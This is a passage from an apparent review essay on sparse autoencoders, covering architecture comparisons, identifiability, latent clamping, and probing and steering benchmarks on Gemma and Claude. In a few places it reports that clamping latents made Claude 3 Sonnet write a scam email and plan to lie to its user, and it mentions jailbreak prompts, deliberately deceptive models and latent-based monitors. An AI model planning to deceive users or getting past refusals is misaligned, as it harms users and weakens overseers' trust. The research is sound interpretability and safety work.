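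Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because it strictly limits the number of active latents on each input, which leaves less room for other solutions. BatchTopK limits only the average. This explanation is plausible, but BatchTopK's assumption matches the data better, since the number of active features in the first version varies from input to input, typically between 15 and 25. TopK's advantage therefore more likely comes from how training proceeds.

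The problem is also unusually crowded. The quantity k·log(K/k), from the guarantees for random dictionaries, is about 101 here for only 100 dimensions. For the team's SAEs on Gemma, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, it is about 980 for 2,304 dimensions. BatchTopK has succeeded on easier data, such as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model with five features. So the experiment shows that architecture can determine the outcome, but not that BatchTopK would fail as badly on a language model.

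In other synthetic studies, Tang and colleagues and Song and colleagues both found that TopK SAEs far outperformed standard ReLU SAEs. The larger gap between architectures than between seeds is therefore not limited to one experiment, though TopK SAEs may have an advantage in these studies because researchers set k to the true value.

The results on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark in which many features occur only with a parent feature, are more complicated. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it, with L0 from 15 to 45, using the standard, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit architectures. (A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time.) The fall in GT-F1 as L0 rose, described earlier, was steady for four of these architectures, but for Matryoshka SAEs, GT-F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30.

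The ranking of these architectures can therefore depend on the L0 used to compare them and on the measure of recovery. SAEBench found the same problem on real models, where the best L0 depended on the score.

### Which differences survive on real models?

Architectures differ most reliably in reconstruction. Chanin compared the gaps between his four very different SAEs with the random movement of each score from one snapshot to the next. The gaps were about 14 times the random movement for mean squared error, five to seven times for the newer sparse probing, 1.8 times for interpretability, and about equal to it or smaller for the two halves of the RAVEL score. He describes picking a winner from one snapshot, using the scores with the lowest ratios, as roughly a coin flip.

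Even on reconstruction, recent architectures can be hard to tell apart. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues on Gemma at an L0 of 160, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs both explained about 85% of the variance. The older ReLU SAE did worse, about as well as the soft-frozen versions of the newer ones, which explained about 79%.

Reconstruction is a reliable way to compare architectures, but it can miss differences in feature recovery, which matter most. In the synthetic data with unequal frequencies, the architectures scored about the same on reconstruction, although TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others. The proxy scores that come closer to measuring recovery are noisier.

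### What a fair comparison needs

A reliable comparison of architectures first requires more seeds. If two architectures differ by one standard deviation of the spread between seeds, a researcher needs about 17 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 95% confidence level. Three runs of each are enough only for differences of about three standard deviations. Chanin's runs of 300 million tokens took about three hours each on one GPU, so 17 runs of two architectures would take about 100 GPU-hours. Running the evaluations cost him much more than the training. The 2019 study took about two and a half GPU-years, which a large laboratory can afford but most researchers writing a single paper cannot.

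Researchers also need to match L0, because an L1 SAE with more active latents will usually reconstruct better than a TopK SAE with fewer, regardless of which design is better. Even at the same L0, one architecture may be near its best value while the other is far from it, so it is better to train each at several values and compare the whole curves. Where the true L0 is unknown, a lower reconstruction error at a low L0 may mean only that the SAE mixes features together more.

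Each baseline needs as much tuning as the new method gets. For SAEs, the learning rate, the rescaling of activations and the treatment of inactive latents can all affect the results. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own design most carefully.

It is less clear what to tune for. Real activations have no labels, and choosing settings by the score one later reports inflates that score. A researcher could tune on synthetic data, where the features are known, and use the same settings on a language model. The 2019 study tested the equivalent with images, and good settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which differ just in the colour of the shapes. A language model's activations differ much more than that from any current synthetic benchmark.

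## Is finding a network's internal variables a different problem from finding the factors behind data?

One important difference is that researchers can run a neural network as often as they like and change its activations along the way, which they can't do with the process behind a photograph. But standard SAE training doesn't use this access. It fits a sparse model to a large collection of activations, a task like the one disentanglement researchers had with images. Interventions on the network can provide the information this training leaves out, though their results so far are mixed.

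### Why the target might be easier

Two SAE papers explicitly distinguish their work from disentanglement. One is *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced an SAE whose encoder computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. They say they study the representations of a trained model instead of learning a representation from data. In their view, "language models have succeeded in learning a disentangled representation of the data", and the SAE only has to recover it.

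In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They distinguish dictionary learning, which assumes "more features than representation dimensions", from disentanglement research, which generally assumed no more features than dimensions.

The larger dictionary is a real difference, but it makes the problem harder, because uniqueness then has to come from sparsity.

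A better reason for optimism is that the network has to use its own variables. Attention and MLP layers both begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so any variable a later layer uses must be accessible through a linear map and whatever simple nonlinear step follows. Images are under no such constraint, because the process that produces a photograph never has to read an object's position back from the pixels. The constraint on networks is still loose, because a later layer can combine several linear readings and so could use a variable represented along a curve, such as the day of the week, without any single direction encoding it.

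### What SAE training leaves out

Suppose two networks are identical up to the layer where a researcher trains an SAE, and that their activations there are

x = p·d₁ + q·d₂

where p and q are sparse variables and d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular directions. The later layers of one network use both p and q to produce its output. The later layers of the other use only p. Since the activations are the same, the SAE will be the same too, with one latent for p and one for q. Both latents describe the activations correctly, but in the second network the latent for q describes something that has no effect on the output.

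Training pushes a network to keep the variables it uses, but puts much less pressure on it to erase the others, so unused variables could easily survive in the residual stream. The SAEs trained on random transformers are an extreme case, because their latents could describe the tokens even though the network had not learned to use that information.

Templeton and colleagues mention a reversal that illustrates the same point. Sparse dictionary learning began as a model of the brain, in which neurons were the sparse factors behind natural images. In SAE research, the neurons' activations are the data, and the latents are the factors behind them.

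A good score on the usual tests also doesn't show that the network uses what the SAE found. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations don't test whether the dictionary contains causally meaningful variables in the model's computation. They also discuss the worry that a powerful encoder could, in principle, draw distinctions that the network's layers can't. This applies to their SAE because its encoder has a sharp threshold and the network has no such steps, but they saw no overall evidence of the problem.

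The variables may also be spread across several layers. Templeton and colleagues believe this is true of many features in large models, because training often doesn't favor keeping a feature in one layer. An SAE on the residual stream can capture what earlier layers contributed to a feature, but it will miss any part that later layers add.

### Latents that track a variable without controlling it

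Menon and colleagues tested whether latents that track known variables also affect the output. Their transformers had two blocks and 128-dimensional activations, and more than 99% of the strings they generated were valid. The team trained SAEs on the output of the first block and looked for latents that matched the variables of each grammar.

In the language of arithmetic expressions, operators come before their operands, so a writer must track how many expressions are still missing. A digit lowers this count by one, and an operator with three operands raises it by two. One latent's activation had a correlation of 0.972 with whether exactly one expression was missing. In the English grammar, the correlation was 0.985 for a latent that tracked adjectives and 0.999 for one that tracked adverbs.

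The team then clamped these latents, fixing each at a chosen value while the network ran. They set the arithmetic latent to its maximum, to zero, and to the negative of its maximum, in case its sign was the reverse of what they expected. They gave the network four unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. If the latent controlled the count, a high value should have made the network stop after one expression. The network produced exactly 4, 1, 2 and 8 at all three settings. Clamping the adjective latent at 11 values did not visibly change the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

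The result shows that a correlation close to 1 does not guarantee an effect, but it may not extend to all other SAEs because some of the SAEs tested were barely sparse. Those with the listed latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs had 1,024 latents and allowed 128 to be active at once, as many as the activation has dimensions. Sparsity hardly constrains such an SAE, and the uniqueness theorems cannot cover it. But the arithmetic latent, which came from a sparser SAE with k = 16, also had no effect.

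The strength of the interventions also matters. The team never pushed a latent beyond its normal maximum, but Templeton and colleagues, who report many successful interventions, often did. When they clamped one latent to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. Clamping a latent for secrecy to five times its maximum led the model to plan to lie to the user. In another case, twice the maximum was enough to change the model's behavior. These results establish that the directions are connected to the behavior. But the network doesn't normally produce such extreme activations, so the results are weaker evidence of what the latents do in ordinary use. Tests within the normal range measure that more directly.

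### Adding the network's output to the training loss

Menon and colleagues concluded that SAE training should itself favor latents with effects. They added a term to the loss that uses pairs of tokens, an idea they took from disentanglement methods that train on related images, such as neighboring video frames. Let z₁ be the code for one token, and let z₂ be the code closest to it among the other tokens of the same sequence. Let g be the rest of the computation, which decodes a code, runs the second block and returns a score for each possible next token. The new term is the mean squared difference between

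g(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂)  and  λg(z₁) + (1 − λ)g(z₂)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh at each training step. With λ = 0.5, for example, a code halfway between the two tokens' codes should produce scores halfway between their scores.

With this loss, the English SAEs contained latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that had the predicted effects. Clamping the adjective latent to high values produced more nouns, because only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar. Clamping verb latents reduced the share of verbs, because a verb cannot follow a verb. The share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply as soon as the mix of words shifted, partly because the test clamped the latent on every token and so gave every word the code of an adjective.

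Training with the loss produced no interpretable latents in the other two languages, and the team's explanation is convincing. The new term is zero when g varies linearly with the codes, so it favors variables that the second block handles almost linearly. The block's MLP is closer to linear than its attention, which compares tokens. What can follow an adjective, verb or adverb never depends on the rest of the sentence, so the MLP can handle these on its own. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is the subject or the object, and bracket matching and arithmetic need a running count, so all of these rely on attention.

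They checked this by clamping an adjective latent and then applying only part of the resulting change. Applying only the change in the MLP's output reproduced almost the whole effect, while applying only the change in the attention output barely changed the predictions.

The term also doesn't directly penalize latents that never affect the output, because moving along one changes neither side of the comparison. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee the useful latents in English, which are an empirical result. Using the network's computation in training changed which variables the SAE found, but it did so by adding another inductive bias.

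### Steering one concept at a time

A latent that has an effect can still affect more than it should. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using about 382,000 sentences.

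Measured by correlation, most latents seemed to concern one concept, but each concept was spread over several latents. Every SAE architecture scored high on disentanglement, a measure from the older field that is 1 if a latent helps predict only one concept and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. Completeness, a companion score that is high when a single latent carries a concept, was fairly low. Classifiers generally needed about ten latents per concept before their accuracy stopped improving.

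The team expected that steering such latents might fail to change the intended concept but would not affect the others. For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, they set the most correlated latent to five times its maximum. They added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that only the steering could change the result, then measured the change in every concept with classifiers on the network's last layer. Selectivity is the change in the intended value divided by the summed changes in the values of all other concepts. Independence compares the effect of a value's own latent on that value with the effects of other concepts' latents on it.

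The table gives the average scores when concepts were only weakly correlated in the training data. SSAEs are SAEs trained on the differences between the activations of paired sentences.

| SAE | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

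Steering moved the intended concepts, but it also moved many others. A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unintended changes added up to about 3.4 times the intended one. That sum covers seven to nine other values, so a typical unintended change was a little under half the size of the intended one. For the TopK SAE on Pythia, it was about 15% of the size. The sum also counts some changes twice, since a shift towards the past tense is also a shift away from the present.

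When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the result almost exactly equalled the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. Each latent affected several concepts on its own, so the side effects did not come from interactions between latents. The researchers conclude that showing that two mechanisms don't interact is not enough to show that each controls only one concept.

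It is less clear that the SAEs are to blame. In dSprites, changing a shape's size leaves its position alone because a programmer wrote the generator that way, but nothing guarantees that concepts inside a language model can be changed separately. Both networks learned from ordinary text, where scientific writing is more often neutral than fantasy is, so the networks themselves may use sentiment to predict domain. If they do, steering a perfect sentiment latent would change both sentiment and domain. The choice of latent may also matter, because earlier work found that the latents best at detecting a concept in the input are rarely the best at controlling it in the output. Four categorical concepts in sentences from a simple grammar are also a narrow sample of what a language model represents.

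### Does a network have only one set of variables?

Identifiability assumes there is a correct set of factors to find. Unlike the dSprites dataset, a network comes with no list of factors, and several incompatible lists may describe it equally well.

Take a tiny network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

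and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. The hidden activation is (0, 0) when both inputs are 0, (1, 0) when one of them is 1, and (2, 1) when both are. At least three dictionaries reconstruct these activations perfectly.

| What the two latents track | Columns | Code when one input is 1 | Code when both are 1 | Change in output from adding 1 to each latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ones; both | (1, 0); (0, 1) | 1; 0 | 2; 1 | +1; −2 |
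| At least one; both | (1, 0); (1, 1) | 1; 0 | 1; 1 | +1; −1 |
| Exactly one; both | (1, 0); (2, 1) | 1; 0 | 0; 1 | +1; 0 |

All three dictionaries give the right output for every input and correctly predict the effect of editing a latent, so running or editing the network gives no reason to prefer one of them. But they suggest different algorithms. In the first, the network counts the ones and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1. In the second, it starts with 1 if at least one input is 1 and subtracts 1 if both are. In the third, it directly detects whether exactly one input is 1.

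The latent for "both" is active on the same inputs in all three dictionaries, but adding 1 to it changes the output by −2, −1 or 0. A clamping test therefore measures the effect of a latent's direction, and may be a poor measure of how much the network depends on the concept the latent tracks. The grammar latents of Menon and colleagues could have failed their clamping test for this reason, even if the network used the variables they tracked.

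The example also shows that SAEs trained with different seeds can agree on a dictionary even when no single dictionary is the right one. If the four inputs are equally common, the third dictionary has 0.75 active latents on average and the others have 1. SAEs limited to one active latent would learn the third with every seed. They would agree because of the sparsity limit, since the network is equally compatible with the other two. With a looser limit, one run might learn the second dictionary and another the third, and neither would be wrong. This differs from the case of nested features, where different seeds could agree on a wrong dictionary.

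*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) tested whether a network's behavior has a single explanation by training small networks on Boolean functions and enumerating the candidate explanations. Several subnetworks could reproduce the same behavior, and one subnetwork could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of its activation space. Because the networks were tiny, the results don't establish how many good explanations a large model has, but they do mean we can't assume there is only one.

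Causal abstraction provides a stricter causal test, though it may not settle the matter. In this framework, an algorithm explains a network if some map links the algorithm's variables to the network's activations, so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network. Researchers check this by replacing the part of an activation that stands for a variable with the value that part takes on another input.

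*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be any function, which makes this test uninformative. Roughly speaking, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and run the algorithm itself. In an experiment, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for indirect object identification, a task those models couldn't do.

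Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test meaningful again, but linearity is an inductive bias. Access to the network's computation gives researchers much more to test, but as with images, they still have to assume something about the form of the variables.

The assumption can be useful. Templeton and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, which researchers first expected to record whether each square held a black or a white piece. It turned out to record whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Some descriptions of a network are clearly better than others, even if no single one is best. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a stranger example, in which a small transformer learned to do modular addition with a Fourier transform, and researchers understood this only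 afterwards. Such cases are the main argument for unsupervised methods such as SAEs, because a list of the variables researchers expected would have left out the right ones.

How much uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve other practical goals. By that standard, all three descriptions of the tiny network are good. Uniqueness matters much more for a claim that a network lacks some variable, because another equally valid description might contain it.

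### When the network's variables are the data's factors

The two problems might turn out to be nearly the same. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) and *Complete or Sparse* both rely on the idea that a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the factors behind them, up to a linear map. The network's activations would then be a linear function of the factors, so an SAE trained on those activations would be looking for the factors behind the data, with the hardest part already done. The network could recover this much because it had labels, and the 2019 theorem applies only to learning without them.

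The argument rests on a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues. The data is x = g(z), where z holds the factors and g is a nonlinear function, and the network's representation is f(x). If the network and a linear classifier on top of it together reach the lowest possible classification loss, f(g(z)) is a linear function of z.

Klindt and colleagues illustrate the linearity with an image model. They added its representations of a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its representation of a picture with both. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat. Across ten examples, the effect was statistically significant in the representations but not in the raw pixels. This is encouraging, but ten examples of objects side by side are far from a test of the whole theory. They also point out that a plain sum would fail for some scenes, because adding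 "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same result whichever shape is blue.

The theorem's conditions are demanding:

- The factors lie on a sphere and fall into clusters related to the classes. They are dense, whereas sparse coding needs sparse ones.
- Training reaches the global optimum, which nobody can confirm for a large network.
- Every factor matters for the task. A network has no reason to keep a factor that its labels never depend on.
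- The representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors.

The last condition is the most awkward for SAEs, because it rules out having more features than dimensions, the kind of superposition SAEs are meant to undo. If it held, and the factors were independent and non-Gaussian, linear independent component analysis would be enough and an overcomplete dictionary would be unnecessary. Klindt and colleagues list this mismatch among the open questions.

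Predicting the next token is a form of classification, but the theorem covers only the representation that the linear classifier reads, which in a language model is the last layer. Researchers often train SAEs on middle layers, as Templeton and colleagues did, and the theorem doesn't establish what those layers contain.

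## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

In 2019 Locatello and colleagues asked disentanglement researchers to demonstrate concrete practical benefits, and critics later asked the same of SAE researchers. *EIS XIII*, a 2024 critique of Anthropic's SAE research, argued that this research had yet to show any practical advantage over baselines. Since then, simpler methods have usually beaten SAEs at detecting or controlling concepts that researchers can name in advance. SAEs have done better at helping people notice things they weren't looking for, although simple methods can often find those too.

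### Detecting a known concept

An SAE probe is a classifier built on a few SAE latents. If latents match concepts, an SAE probe has fewer accidental patterns to fit than a linear probe, so it should do better when labelled examples are few or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. It compared SAE probes using 16 or 128 latents per task, picked as in SAEBench's sparse probing, with five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations.

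The team tested whether SAE probes help someone who trains every available classifier and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They ran this selection with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the results on new data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't help when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. Wrong labels would make validation unreliable, so for that case the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

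SAE probes also tended to generalise worse when the test data differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the team then tested the probes on French translations. A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The latent hardly responded to the phrase in any language but English, so it detected the English words rather than the concept the task was about.

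Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baselines combine information from all tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team writes that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to win.

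### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts and for steering a model towards them, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of them written by GPT-4o-mini to express it. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A fluent response that followed the instruction but only partly included the concept would be rated 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5, while a response without the concept would score 0.

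| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
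| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The 500 concepts came from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Every concept therefore nominally had a matching latent, but a wrong description counted against the SAE even when the latent was good. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the poor results. The last two rows suggest how much, since most of the detection gap disappeared when they used the labelled examples to pick the latent. But counting words did about as well, so this is not a strong result, and the latents picked this way were no better at steering.

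### Can better latents close the steering gap?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been steering with latents that detect a concept but don't control it. One latent in Gemma responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model just repeat "school". Amplifying another latent, whose decoder column promotes the word "hair", produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

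They gave each latent an output score, which took only one run of the model. They amplified the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measured how likely the model became to produce the words that the latent's column promotes. Latents rarely scored high on both this measure and a similar one for inputs. They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only the latents with high output scores.

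| Steering score on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, reported by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but only part of it comes from their filter, and the rest must come from something else in their setup. At layer 31, their unfiltered score was already 2.8 times the score in AxBench, and the filter raised it by only about a fifth. The filtered scores also cover only the concepts whose latents passed, while the LoRA scores cover all 500. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that the filter removed its latent.

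*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how the average score changes as a filter keeps more or fewer concepts. Its own filter uses a language model to judge each latent from evidence about both its inputs and its effects. This filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than filtering by output score. If both percentages refer to the same measure, filtering by output score was about 6% worse than not filtering. The test used layer 20 of the smaller Gemma, so the output score may still help in other layers or models.

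The most hopeful reply for SAEs comes from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, who replaced the automatic descriptions with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users give their posts. They looked for latents that were active mainly on posts with a particular tag, and kept up to 50 pairs of latent and tag per forum. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Dropping the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, so choosing latents by when they were active was nearly enough. This fits poorly with the claim that detecting and steering are separate jobs, though the tags may have picked out clearer concepts.

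Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their paper's title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but they found that prompting still did better. Their comparison with LoRA is uneven, because they took its score from AxBench, which used other concepts and layers, and they selected concepts for which the SAE had a good latent. They argue that the comparison with prompting is unfair because the model was trained to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the question is how well SAEs describe the model, but prompting is still the better choice for someone who only wants the model to write about a given topic.

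Steering with a single latent may also be the wrong method. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best choice, and that latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction steer about equally well. The SAE may have split one concept across these latents.

### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

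Google DeepMind's interpretability team once named scaling SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported a test of whether this work was proving useful. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were eventually going to help with ambitious safety goals.

The team trained probes to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They used about 4,000 training prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get past a model's refusals. The final test used other datasets and different jailbreaks, along with harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking to have it put in capital letters. They expected a probe on a few latents to generalise better than a linear probe, which can pick up many incidental patterns.

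The linear probe, on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, did better on the new prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes on single latents didn't fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents did, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Briefly retraining the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction had almost the same AUROC as the original probe on familiar prompts but scored 0.048 lower on new ones, so the SAE was discarding information that the probe needed on new prompts.

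Smith and colleagues are unsure why. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAE may have learned those concepts badly. The latents may also represent misleading patterns just as well as the real signal, in which case using fewer latents gives no protection against those patterns.

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority, at least in the short term. It cited its own result, negative results from other groups on probing, steering and unlearning, and known flaws such as absorption. It still expected SAEs to remain in its toolkit. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga overstates the decision by saying the team was "stopping work on them". The post defends SAEs as the best attempt so far to break a model's thinking into concepts, and calls giving up on them an overcorrection.

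Smith and colleagues planned to turn to comparing models, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (December 2025) described a broader move by the team, away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards work it could check on proxy tasks connected to safety. He drew on Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet recognises when it is being tested, where simple activation steering had worked better than more complex methods.

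### Is probing a fair test?

Marks, a defender of SAEs, argued in an exchange about the post that the probing experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few sensible concepts, and that the result was not evidence against SAEs in particular. He said that even an SAE that split activations perfectly and completely into understandable concepts might not make a better classifier than a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the true features might have offered only a mild advantage in their own study.

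Another commenter pointed out that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that humans have already defined. The model might use a slightly different concept that matches the benchmark's labels for harmful intent on nearly all prompts. An SAE that found the model's concept would score lower on the benchmark but could better predict what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

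A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision was based on all the evidence together, and that a large gap was still a bad sign, because either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or the SAE had failed to find it. The probing results count against using SAEs to detect harmful prompts, since a linear probe works better and takes less compute, but they don't show that latents fail to match the model's features.

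### Finding what nobody was looking for

SAEs had one clear success in the same DeepMind project. The team had taken its harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, and one of the latents that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the final tests, so the linear probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read the prompts themselves.

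Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in two datasets. In a dataset of text by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that responded mostly to punctuation was a good classifier. ChatGPT's passages more often ended with a full stop, and human ones with a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, predictions from another latent repeatedly differed from the labels and were often right. The majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences from that dataset.

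The SAE latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate at judging grammar across all the sentences. The latent did better on the mislabelled sentences, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. It is still useful for flagging suspicious labels.

In both cases, the team found that logistic regression could have revealed the same problem. In the punctuation case, they ran the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looked at where it responded most. This weakens the case for SAEs, but the comparison favors logistic regression because the researchers already knew what to look for when they tried it. A fairer test would give the same flawed dataset to two groups with different tools.

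Auditing games come closer to this. In these games, investigators try to find a problem that other researchers deliberately trained into a model. Marks, who worked on one, reported that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline there. He took this mainly as evidence that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had thought.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a position paper, argues that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher supplies the concept, such as probing and steering, while the successes come from tasks where the goal is to discover concepts, such as those that bias a model's outputs or predict patients' health. It recommends using SAEs for discovery. This explanation fits most of the evidence here, but it also shifts the case for SAEs to tasks that are harder to score and where strong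 baselines are less common.

SAEs have had some successes. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which labelled data was scarce and suppressing SAE latents beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues consider such settings somewhat niche. Marks had used SAE latents to make a profession classifier ignore gender without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later did well on the same task, and he concluded that the task was easier than expected. He still thinks using latents is promising where nobody can collect data that separates the wanted cue from the unwanted one.

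### Does a useful tool need the right features?

Sharkey and colleagues take a practical view of understanding, under which an SAE can be useful even if its latents aren't the model's true features. Smith and colleagues likewise write that debugging strange failures or detecting deception may require only a decent approximation of what a model computes. A comment on their post compares SAEs to clustering algorithms. Two clusterings of the same texts can differ, and either might reveal that half the texts are spam.

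This argument answers the objection that dictionaries aren't unique, but it isn't a reason to prefer an SAE to a simpler method. It also works only where a mistake in the dictionary would show up in some other way.

Exploration meets this condition. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an SAE contains a latent that would expose a particular flaw in a dataset. With three independently trained SAEs, the chance that at least one does is 78%, and a misleading latent wastes only the time spent checking it. Steering is similar, because a researcher can see whether the text changed as intended, so it doesn't matter whether another seed would have produced the same latent.

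Using one SAE to compare two datasets is also fairly safe, since the same dictionary describes both. Smith and colleagues note that the SAE doesn't have to come from the model that will be trained on the data. One could use Gemma's public SAEs to find a flaw in data meant for a much larger model, without training a new SAE.

A monitor that relies on particular latents is harder to maintain. Engineers can measure its errors on labelled examples as long as the model and the SAE stay fixed. If they update the model and retrain the SAE, a latent the monitor used may be gone or cover different cases, and they would then have to find and test a replacement.

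Seed dependence is a bigger problem when comparing two models, because ordinary SAEs would give each model its own dictionary. If an auditor trained one SAE on a model before fine-tuning and another afterwards, many latents could lack a match just because the seeds differed, even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The auditor would need to train SAEs with several seeds on each model, and could then look for latents that recur reliably in one model and never appear in the other. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single dictionary for several models at once, but the auditor would still miss anything that dictionary leaves out.

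Seed dependence most undermines claims that a model lacks a concept, such as a claim based on the missing deception latent. Marks thinks many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which depends on a complete account of the model, and he agrees that those people should be disappointed. In the harmful-intent test, someone who searched the original Gemma Scope latents for a clean detector of harmful intent would not have found one, and might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't represent the concept. But the linear probe, using the same activations, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly.

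## Which remedies from disentanglement research and dictionary learning have been tried?

Researchers have tried several remedies on SAEs, and most make separate training runs agree more. There is much less evidence that the learned features also get closer to the network's own, and most of that evidence comes from synthetic data that fit the remedy's assumptions.

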